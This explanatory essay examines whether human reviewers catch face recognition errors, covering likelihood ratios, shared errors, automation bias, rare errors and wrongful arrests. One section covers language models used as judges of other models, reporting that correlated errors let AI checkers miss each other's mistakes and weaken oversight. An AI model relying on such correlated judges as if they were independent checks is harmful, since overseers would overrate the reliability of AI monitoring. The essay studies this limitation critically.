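Poor reference data can do more damage, because they distort the likelihood ratio, the one number that is supposed to be objective. In the invented example, a score of 0.7 had a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. Suppose those curves came from mugshots, but the case involves a dim security video, and on such videos mated scores average 0.5 and non-mated scores average 0.35. The correct ratio for a score of 0.7 is then about 62. Even with correct arithmetic, an expert who used the mugshot curves would overstate the evidence nearly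 fiftyfold.

Large ratios are especially hard to support because they depend on how often strangers get very high scores. According to Aggadi and colleagues, the UK regulator's guidance suggests that values above 1,000 are unlikely when data are limited. The Court of Appeal went further in *R v T*, a 2010 shoe print case, and rejected numerical likelihood ratios for such evidence because the database of shoes was too unreliable. Many forensic statisticians criticized the judgment, partly because even a purely verbal opinion depends on some idea of how common the shoes are.

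The same criticism applies to face matches. When an examiner reports "strong support" without a number, poor reference data is still a problem, but it is harder for a defence lawyer to find. If no suitable reference photographs exist, nobody can calculate how strong the match is, though the police can still follow it up as a lead. Adding an examiner's opinion doesn't necessarily fix this, because multiplying the software's likelihood ratio by the examiner's is valid only if the software and the examiner don't tend to confuse the same faces.

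## Whether people miss the same errors as the machine

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000, and a reviewer wrongly accepts two in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly accept only two pairs in a million. But if the same lookalikes fool them both, the number could be as high as 1,000.

### When two error rates multiply

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one judge's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The truth has to be fixed because any two good judges usually agree just by both being right. Two judges who are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 82 percent of cases. To find out whether the reviewer shares the software's false matches, a tester has to look only at pairs of different people and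 check whether the reviewer is more likely to accept those the software accepted than those it rejected. Pairs of the same person need a separate comparison, because reviewers might share the software's misses but not its false matches.

Software and a human reviewer can make the same mistakes even if they work in completely different ways. Suppose that 10,000 of a million pairs of strangers are lookalikes. The software accepts 1,000 of the lookalikes as matches, the reviewer accepts 2,000, and neither accepts any other pair. Even if their mistakes among the lookalikes are unrelated, the reviewer will accept a fifth of the software's false matches. Both will therefore accept the same 200 pairs, a hundred times as many as multiplying their overall error rates would predict.

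Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for this overlap. They apply it to language models, but it holds for any two judges:

share both wrongly accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false cases that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, judges with error rates of 10 and 5 percent both accept 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, and 5 percent if their errors overlap as much as possible. A weak correlation matters more when errors are rare. In the lookalike example, ρ is only about 0.14 but accounts for 198 of the 200 pairs.

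The rate at which false matches get past both the software and the reviewer always equals the software's false match rate times the share of its false matches that the reviewer accepts. In the example, that is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 5, or 1 in 5,000. A test on random strangers can't measure the second number, because reviewers have to be shown the software's actual false matches.

### How people judge the machine's false matches

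Edakoth and colleagues did this with four commercial algorithms. They sorted each algorithm's false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would pass at 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in a million. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged nine false matches and three true pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit and without seeing the machine's answers.

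The volunteers confirmed 67 percent of the true pairs. The table shows how often they accepted the false matches. The middle acceptance rate follows from the published sensitivity and bias, and the last two columns are likelihood ratios calculated from the acceptance rates.

| FMR band | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | "Same" multiplies the odds by | "Different" multiplies the odds by |
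|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 7.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 6.4 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 3.2 | 0.42 |

Untrained people caught about four in five of the false matches in the highest band, so they don't share all of the machine's errors. But the share they missed more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest, so the pairs a strict algorithm comes closest to wrongly accepting are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong.

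Edakoth and colleagues report that detection fell from 91.5 percent to 79 percent. They describe this as a fall of more than half, but it was the misses that more than doubled. They also warn that strict settings increase the risk in work that relies on human review. A stricter setting does make reviewers less useful, because they miss a larger share of the false matches, but it still makes the whole process safer, because there are far fewer false matches to miss. At the volunteers' rates, a million comparisons of strangers would leave about 88 undetected false matches with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and about two with it set for 1 in 100,000, assuming that people do no worse on pairs above the highest band.

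The results also varied by algorithm. In the lowest band, volunteers accepted about 6 percent of one algorithm's false matches and 11 percent of another's. In the highest band, the rate ranged from about 17 to 29 percent across algorithms. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers take these differences into account.

That is good advice, but this experiment can't show which algorithm to buy because it used only three false matches from each algorithm in each band. Hundreds of people judged every pair, so the averages for those pairs are precise, but the algorithms might have ranked differently with three other pairs. The overall figures also come from few pairs of faces, nine for the 21 percent and six for the 67 percent, because some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test.

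The experiment shows that an organization can't rely on a standard test to measure its reviewers, because their scores are likely to overstate how well they will catch a strict algorithm's mistakes. People's sensitivity is between 1.64 and 1.75 on an updated version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose makers chose the pairs partly by human judgment. In the experiment, it was 1.24 on the highest band of false matches.

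### What a reviewer's verdict is worth

If a reported match has a 50 percent chance of being right, a volunteer's verdict of "same person" raises that chance to 89 percent in the lowest band (odds of about 8 to 1) and 76 percent in the highest (about 3 to 1). This evidence is useful but much weaker than it might sound in court. Suppose a reviewer confirms 67 percent of true pairs and wrongly accepts only 1 in 1,000 random strangers. A lawyer who used those rates would multiply the odds by 670, overstating the evidence by a factor of about 200 for a match in the highest band.

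The verdict of "different people" matters more for deciding whether to keep review, because a reviewer changes the outcome only by rejecting a match. This verdict multiplies the odds that a match is true by 0.36 in the lowest band and 0.42 in the highest, so it is about equally informative in both. Given these rates, if half the matches are true, the volunteers' review meets the condition for being worthwhile when a false match does at least 0.42 times as much harm as losing a true one. If 99 percent of matches are true, a false match has to do 36 times as much harm in the lowest band and 41 times as much in the highest.

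The volunteers' main weakness in this calculation is that they reject a third of the true pairs. If they confirmed 95 percent of the true pairs and still accepted 21 percent of the false matches, the break-even figure at 99 percent would fall from 41 to about 6. An organization that considers only whether its reviewers accept the machine's false matches could miss the larger problem of reviewers rejecting true ones.

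These figures probably understate how well people do in ordinary verification, because the researchers chose difficult pairs. The false matches were the highest-scoring ones in each band, and the true pairs were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold. A typical true match would score higher, and people might confirm it more often. Trained reviewers would probably do better too.

In other ways the test was too easy. All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and they came from only about 2,000 people, so there were few chances to find an extremely close lookalike. Reviewers at work can also usually see the machine's answer. In an experiment by Carragher and Hancock, seeing it led people to miss mistakes they would normally have caught.

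### Closer lookalikes from larger galleries

A search can draw its false matches from the whole gallery, so a better algorithm or a larger gallery may make the reviewer's task harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older software with lists from newer deep-learning software. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, people using the newer lists were less likely to choose the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject everybody when he wasn't, because the other candidates looked more like the person in the probe.

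This doesn't mean that police should go back to older software, because a newer algorithm is also more likely to put the right person on the list. A force might therefore find more culprits even if its examiners do worse with each list. But the force can't assume that error rates measured before an upgrade still apply after it, and when a search returns an innocent person, its examiners may be more likely than before to miss the error.

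Heyer and colleagues gave candidate lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to Australian government employees who compare faces for a living. The employees made more false alarms and fewer correct identifications with longer lists. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it may make the reviewer less likely to find them.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* then reports an experiment on gallery size, in which 104 students played witnesses. They learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from those of other men, then viewed a lineup of six faces one at a time. Some lineups included that man. In the others, an algorithm had replaced him with the closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The other five faces, called fillers, stayed the same.

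| Man in the suspect's place | Chose him | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In a fair lineup, witnesses should choose an innocent suspect about as often as they choose the average filler. They chose the lookalike 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the smallest gallery and 2.4 times as often with the largest. A witness's choice of the suspect is therefore weaker evidence when the software has searched more faces. It multiplies the odds that he is the right man by about 6.7 (54.9 divided by 8.2) with the smallest gallery and by about 2.7 with the largest.

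The experiment leaves it unclear how steadily the problem grows with gallery size. Participants wrongly chose the lookalike about as often with 5,000 photographs as with 500, but more than twice as often with the largest gallery. Only six lookalikes came from that gallery, and participants chose them 21 times, so one or two very close resemblances could explain much of the increase. The faces were also all of Black men. The result still fits the reasonable expectation that a larger gallery will contain closer lookalikes, and real police galleries can hold tens of millions of photographs.

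The researchers conclude that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among people who picked anyone, average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery. That was significantly higher than for the middle one (5.4) but not significantly higher than for the smallest (5.8).

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff shows how a witness can repeat the software's mistake. Detroit police searched for a face from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photograph of her. Police put another old photograph of her in a lineup, and the victim chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Both identifications relied on her face, so their agreement was poor evidence that she was the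 culprit. Her pregnancy was better evidence because it didn't depend on whom she resembled.

### Two algorithms that make the same mistakes

If an organization replaced its reviewers with a second algorithm, that algorithm may share more of the first one's mistakes than a person would, even though it would be faster and more accurate than most people. The two neural networks tested by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues made 231 and 269 errors on 5,460 pairs of faces. They had 137 errors in common, compared with about 11 if the errors had been unrelated.

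The overlap remains large when same-person and different-person pairs are counted separately. The two networks made 71 and 88 false matches, respectively, and shared 33 of them. They missed 160 and 181 true matches and shared 104. If half the pairs showed the same person and the networks' errors were independent, they would share about two false matches and 11 misses. The second network repeated nearly half of the first one's false matches, although it was wrong about fewer than one pair in 20 overall.

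One likely reason is that both networks had the same training set of about ten million photographs. Two leading commercial algorithms with different training data might share fewer errors. But buying from two companies doesn't guarantee different training data, since both could have used the same public photographs.

People were much better at catching the false matches. When Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues averaged people's answers in groups of three, the groups repeated only 4.8 percent of them. That is well below the 21 percent in the highest band of the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Averaging three people's answers removes some individual mistakes. The networks also wrongly matched roughly one pair of strangers in 40, so most of their false matches would never pass a strict threshold. Some false matches were easier to reject because participants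 saw the two people as differing in sex or ethnic appearance.

People shared more of the networks' missed matches. They wrongly rejected about 30 percent of the true pairs they saw, mostly ones the networks had also missed, and they did worst when both networks had missed the match. This would affect an officer at a passport gate, who has to identify genuine travellers the machine has rejected, but not a reviewer who sees only reported matches.

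Adding a second person isn't always a solution either, because two reviewers with similar backgrounds might well miss the same false match. In the same experiment, White participants misjudged 10 percent of pairs of White faces and 45 percent of pairs of Black faces, while Black participants misjudged 4 percent of pairs of Black faces and 55 percent of pairs of White faces. Asian participants didn't follow this pattern, and each figure comes from only part of a set of 543 pairs.

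Choosing who works together can make pairs of reviewers more accurate. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of random pairs of people on their main test, the pairs reached an average AUC of 0.946, about the same as the machine alone. Choosing partners to maximize the group's accuracy raised the average to 0.973. The researchers used the same test to choose the partners and to measure the improvement, so it would probably be smaller with new faces. Even so, a rule that requires two people to check every match could work much better if the organization also considers whom to pair.

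### One mistake in 130 shops

An error can also spread when many places use the same system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found an extreme example in its case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. In five days, the company's face recognition software matched people to a single stored photograph over 900 times, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Almost all of these alerts must have been false, since one person could hardly have visited so many shops in that time.

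According to the FTC's complaint, two outside companies supplied and operated the technology. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* adds that employees acted on some of the technology's matches, for example by asking customers to leave. It also reports that a single photograph that Bronx staff uploaded in May 2020 had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of Rite Aid's total.

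Because the 130 shops shared a system, one bad photograph caused trouble in all of them. If they had used unrelated systems, a photograph that caused errors in one probably wouldn't have caused them in the rest. Reviewers in each shop were also poorly placed to discover the pattern, because the 900 alerts came to about seven per shop, and an employee who saw seven might reasonably have thought that a known shoplifter kept coming back. Somebody at head office could have spotted the problem by counting the alerts for each photograph, without comparing any faces.

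Using different systems doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of repetition. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But if one model underrates an applicant, other employers' models may do the same.

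### Language models that check one another

Shared errors matter well beyond face recognition because many companies now use one language model to check another's work. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

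*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that harder questions explain little of it. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but when reviewing, it may also be less likely to notice another good model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

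Adding more judges has limited value if they all tend to be wrong together. A common way to estimate how many independent opinions a panel is worth is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.36, a panel of 21 is worth about 2.6 independent judges, and no panel, however large, can be worth more than 2.8. The 21 judges are a real panel from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about two.

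The two papers differ on whether such a panel is still worthwhile. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best judge beat the panel on two sets of questions, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, and the panel was ahead by only 0.2 points on the third. A panel can evidently help, but the number of judges doesn't reliably predict how much.

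Using models from different companies may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as how similar their errors were, so switching to a checker from a different family could bring no benefit if that checker is less accurate.

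### How to measure the overlap

The most direct test of a face recognition system is to show reviewers false matches that the system makes at its normal threshold, pairs of strangers that it correctly rejects, and true matches. If reviewers accept 1 percent of the stranger pairs that the system rejects but 20 percent of its false matches, they share many of its errors. If the two figures are about the same, multiplying the system's error rate by the reviewers' is reasonable. The true matches show how often reviewers reject a correct match. They should be a random sample of the system's true matches, since using only the most difficult ones would make review look worse than it is.

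The test needs many different faces. A tester would need around 250 unrelated false matches to measure an acceptance rate of about 20 percent to within 5 percentage points. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, the figure for the highest band was based on nine. If the reviewers check search results, the false matches should again come from the full gallery.

An organization can also find some errors without knowing who is in the photographs. Gorbett and colleagues ask language models to judge both a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share that error. A chain of shops could check its alerts in a similar way, since two alerts for the same person in New York and Seattle within an hour can't both be right. This gives only a minimum number of errors,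 because it would miss cases such as a customer whom the software and the staff consistently mistake for the same local shoplifter.

The organization should then test the alternatives to human review on the same pairs. If 990 of 1,000 reported matches are true, the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier examples stops eight of the ten false ones and loses 99 true ones. A second algorithm with the same overlap as the networks tested by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues would repeat 46 percent of the false matches and confirm about 97 percent of the true ones, again assuming that half of their pairs were true. It would stop about five false matches and lose about 30 true ones. The algorithm shares more of the machine's errors than the reviewer does, but it would be a better check than the reviewer unless a false match did more than about 26 times as much harm as a lost true one.

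## How reviewers perform in working conditions

Most participants in the experiments described so far were volunteers who compared two photographs at a time. Passport officers and police analysts often have a harder task. They may have to pick one face from a list of lookalikes while other work waits, knowing which face the software ranks highest. Many also rarely see the kind of error they are supposed to catch.

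### Passport officers and candidate lists

Australia's passport office looks for fraud by searching its existing passport photographs for each new applicant's face. If the applicant already has a passport under another name, the application is probably fraudulent. The software returns the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of eight faces from a gallery of more than a million passport photographs. On half the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. The other lists showed only other people. In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each and answered correctly on 45 percent of the lists for adults, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children. The second experiment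 included passport office staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

The passport officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and staff who used the software checked about 60 lists a day. But the officers did no better than untrained people, and the longest-serving officers were no more accurate than the newest. Individual accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

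Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the officers, without catching any fraud, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the officers were. It is also too simple to estimate how well the whole system works by halving an algorithm's benchmark score, as White and colleagues suggest, because the benchmark covers only searches with a match to find, while the officers' score also covers lists of strangers. In Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), one of the researchers says the average person chose the wrong face 40 percent of the time, which is more worrying for police work.

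The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to answer that nobody matched. Their skill would therefore be more useful for protecting innocent suspects than for finding frauds that other reviewers miss. The study included only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and it couldn't establish whether that advantage came from talent, training or feedback from colleagues.

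The make-up of the gallery may also have affected accuracy. Participants judged 52 percent of the lists correctly for non-Caucasian applicants and 48 percent for Caucasian applicants. White and colleagues suggest that the software could find closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian.

*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that longer lists of candidate faces made the task harder, even for experienced reviewers. People reached their correct answers quickly and tended to guess when their first search failed, so a reviewer who spends a long time on a list may be guessing rather than taking care.

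### Seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers usually know what the software has decided before they look at the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how much this affects them. Volunteers looked at 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

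| Label | Accepted when the faces matched | Accepted when they didn't | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels did not significantly affect volunteers' ability to tell faces apart, but they changed how much evidence volunteers needed before answering "same person". It is therefore unlikely that volunteers had stopped looking at the faces.

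Someone who reviews reported matches always sees the equivalent of a "same person" label. In this experiment, that label raised the share of false matches that people accepted from 19 to 25 percent. It also made them slightly less likely to reject true matches. A rejection was therefore about as informative as before (it multiplied the odds of a match by 0.37 in both cases), but people rejected fewer false matches, which is a serious loss where a false match could put someone in jail.

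Eighteen percent of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and 8 percent distrusted a computer's, yet labels from either source influenced them equally. This is a problem whenever a second reviewer knows the first one's answer. When British police search their national database, a trained operator looks at the results and passes any match to an investigating officer. The officer reviews it knowing that both the software and the operator have already chosen that face.

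Telling people to ignore the software's answer doesn't stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels even after being told to disregard them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's answer swayed people more when the people in the images wore masks. A reviewer may therefore rely most on the software when a hat or scarf hides part of a suspect's face, which can also make the software less reliable.

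The order of a candidate list can have a similar effect. In 2012, Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on the print at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Some fingerprint examiners now want to hide the scores and shuffle every list, which would take little effort.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

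In White and colleagues' experiments, half the lists contained the applicant. By one estimate they cite, about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. White and colleagues expect officers to do worse at work than in the test, partly because earlier studies found that people who check identity photographs miss more impostors when impostors are rare.

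A better machine creates the same problem for people who review its matches, because fewer of those matches are false. Boredom may be part of the reason, but even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve a larger share of false matches as they became rarer. Suppose that a share p of reported matches are true, and that a false match is C times as serious as losing a true one. If the reviewer's impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the response bias that does the least harm is:

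c = ln(C × (1 − p) / p) / d′

When most matches are true, c is negative, so the reviewer should lean towards "same person". The table applies the formula to a reviewer who has a sensitivity of 1.8 and treats both mistakes as equally serious (C = 1). Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers had about the same sensitivity on the easiest band of false matches.

| Share of matches that are true | False matches per 1,000 | Share of false matches approved | False matches stopped | True matches lost |
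|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 18% | 408 | 92 |
| 90% | 100 | 63% | 37 | 15 |
| 99% | 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The reviewer's eyesight and effort are the same in every row. When 99 matches in 100 are true, a reviewer who slightly doubts a match is more likely to be wrong than the machine is. The most accurate policy is therefore to approve nearly everything, which makes the review almost pointless.

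A stricter threshold can also leave the reviewer with closer lookalikes. The volunteers had a sensitivity of 1.24 on the hardest band. At that sensitivity, the ideal reviewer in the third row would catch only about one false match in 1,000.

Real reviewers don't adjust this much. They usually catch more false matches than the formula predicts and reject many more true ones, as the volunteers did when they overruled an accurate machine.

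The formula does suggest a remedy, which is for an organization to tell its reviewers how serious each mistake is and accept that they will reject more true matches. Telling them only to be accurate encourages them to approve almost everything. If a false match is 99 times as serious as a lost true one, the ideal reviewer in the third row should approve only 18 percent of false matches instead of 95 percent, even though this means rejecting 18 percent of the true ones.

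*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller et al., 2024) found that face recognition software helps people notice rare mismatches but can also bias their judgment. If the software correctly warns a border officer that one traveller in hundreds doesn't match the passport, the officer knows whom to examine more closely. But if the software wrongly accepts an impostor, the officer gets no warning.

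### Working against the clock

Time pressure gives reviewers another reason to rely on the machine. Hua and colleagues showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a machine that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again.

The machine's advice improved people's accuracy under every time limit, and it helped most when they had the least time. But when the machine was wrong, people's second answers were less accurate than their first. Even with the advice, people were less accurate on average than the machine.

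The experiment has some limits as a model of review. The photographs disappeared before the machine's answer appeared, so participants couldn't look at them again, as a passport officer could. The machine was wrong on only six of the 78 pairs. An earlier version with easier faces produced the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, but officers may also have to inspect the document and ask questions in that time. More time doesn't guarantee a better answer. The students in White and colleagues' first experiment had no time limit for each list, but they spent only about ten seconds on each and got most of them wrong.

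### What inspectors found in British police forces

After tests showed that the software for Britain's national police database was biased, police leaders said they were confident that their training and procedures protected the public. The government still asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the software.

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, says police ran 291,341 searches of recorded images in the year to 31 March 2026. That is about 15 percent more than the 252,798 searches that POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports for 2024, if the two figures cover the same kinds of search. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Police also didn't always record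 their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

According to CaraComp, 74 percent of the searches returned at least one possible match, but this doesn't show how many matches were right. If half the people police searched for were in the database, and the software returned somebody in every one of those searches, it must also have returned strangers in 48 percent of the remaining searches, or about 70,000 times in the year. If 74 percent were in the database, it might never have returned only strangers. The reviewers could therefore have been the main protection for tens of thousands of innocent people or have had very few false matches to stop.

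The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports that the High Court ruled against keeping such photographs in 2012, and that a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that the database held "probably several million" unlawful images. A false match is especially unfair to someone whose photograph should no longer be in the gallery. Deleting these images would protect them without relying on a reviewer to notice the false match.

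*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the data protection regulator, the ICO, describes good practice and areas for improvement in audits of Essex and Leicestershire police, including Leicestershire's searches of recorded images. In August 2026, the ICO urged police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). Such audits can reveal missing records or weak procedures, but they can't measure how often reviewers accept the wrong face unless someone has established who was in the photographs.

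### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

The arrest of Robert Williams shows how a series of checks can fail. The investigation began with a surveillance image of a thief. An analyst rated the image as poor but searched with it anyway. The United States has no universal minimum standard that would have stopped the search, as Garvie (2023) explains in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, an article for an American association of defence lawyers.

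One of the two algorithms ranked Williams's expired driving licence photograph ninth among 243 candidates, but neither returned his current one. If he had been the thief, the current photograph should have had a good chance of appearing too, so its absence should have made the analyst more cautious.

The analyst did not simply defer to the software's first choice, but chose Williams, whose photograph it had ranked ninth. The length of the list was also a danger, because even a reviewer who wrongly accepted only 1 stranger in 100 would probably have accepted at least one of the 243 candidates. Without an analyst, police might never have suspected Williams, but a system that automatically reported the top candidate could have named another innocent person.

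Detectives should next have looked for other evidence. Michigan State Police face recognition reports carry a warning in capital letters that a match is only a lead and doesn't justify an arrest without further investigation. Instead, according to Garvie, detectives showed the surveillance video to a woman who hadn't seen the crime and asked her to choose from a set of photographs. She chose Williams, and police jailed him.

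By then an algorithm, an analyst and a member of the public had all connected Williams with the thief, but only by his appearance. Police could have learned something new by asking where he was at the time of the theft.

### What wrongful arrests can and cannot show

Other American cases involve similar failures. In New Jersey, a detective compared the suspect's photograph with Nijeer Parks's mugshot and took no other investigative steps before Parks's arrest, according to Garvie. In New York, detectives investigating a sock theft sent a witness a single photograph and asked whether it showed the man who had often visited the shop. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested Christopher Gatlin without finding corroborating evidence. More recently, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how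 not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds.

These cases show that requiring a human check doesn't guarantee a useful one. Garvie describes several ways the process can go wrong before anyone compares the faces. Investigators have pasted another person's eyes onto a photograph, combined blurred pictures of two people into one, and searched with a picture of a celebrity who supposedly resembled the suspect. The candidate list may also display arrest records, so a reviewer can end up choosing someone because their record fits the crime rather than because their face matches the photograph.

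But the cases can't show how often review fails. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because defendants don't always learn that police used face recognition. Garvie notes that arrest warrant applications often don't mention it. Some innocent people may also plead guilty. Parks considered doing so because he feared a 20-year sentence.

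Known wrongful arrests also don't show how many errors reviewers stopped, because there is usually no news story when an analyst correctly rejects everyone on a list of possible matches. Two police forces might each arrest one innocent person because of a false match, even if the first force's reviewers stopped one of two false matches and the second's stopped 999 of 1,000. Newspapers would report one wrongful arrest in each city, although review worked far better in the second.

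Dividing nine wrongful arrests by the thousands of arrests that followed face searches would therefore produce a meaningless error rate. The nine cases also don't justify letting the software decide alone. In the Williams and Parks cases, the software returned the wrong candidate and people failed to investigate properly, so removing the people would not have supplied the missing evidence.

### Better review, and how to test it

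Defenders of human review can reasonably reply that these failures call for better review. This argument is strongest for police investigations, where officers often failed to look for evidence beyond the suspect's face. A rule like Indiana's, which requires other evidence before a lineup, targets that failure.

It is harder to know how much people could improve at comparing faces. White and colleagues' results suggest choosing reviewers by test, since individual scores varied widely and other research has found that such differences are stable. White and colleagues also cite evidence that feedback and group decisions can improve accuracy. The experiments by Howard and Dror suggest hiding the scores and ranks, and having reviewers record their own answers before they see the machine's. Shorter lists should help too, although they will sometimes leave out the right person.

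Experience alone doesn't seem to help, and White and colleagues note that some recommended comparison methods have failed to improve accuracy in tests. Even the specialist examiners were wrong about almost a third of the lists. Better staff wouldn't solve the problem of rare errors either, because even an attentive expert has reason to trust a machine that is nearly always right.

Cost is not a convincing excuse for poor review in serious police cases. Having a specialist spend ten minutes on each of the 291,341 British searches would take about 48,600 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time jobs across all forces. The same care would be much harder to justify for every airport passenger.

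Defenders of human review can say that it works when reviewers catch an error and that it wasn't done properly when they miss one, so "better review" may become the answer to every failure. To avoid this, police would need to define good review in advance and keep records that could show it isn't good enough.

Those records should include every search, even when the reviewer rejected every candidate. For each search, police should keep the original image and any edited version, the software version and threshold, and the full candidate list with its scores. They should also record the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the machine's, how long the review took, and what other evidence investigators had found before they made an arrest. Garvie reports that few American agencies have rules for keeping records of their searches. By the time a court orders police to disclose a candidate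 list, the list may no longer exist.

The records also need to include reliable outcomes, such as DNA results or a confirmed alibi. A conviction isn't enough, because it may depend on the same mistaken identification. Police should investigate a random sample of the candidates reviewers rejected, with strict limits to protect the innocent. Otherwise, nobody will know how many culprits the reviewers dismissed.

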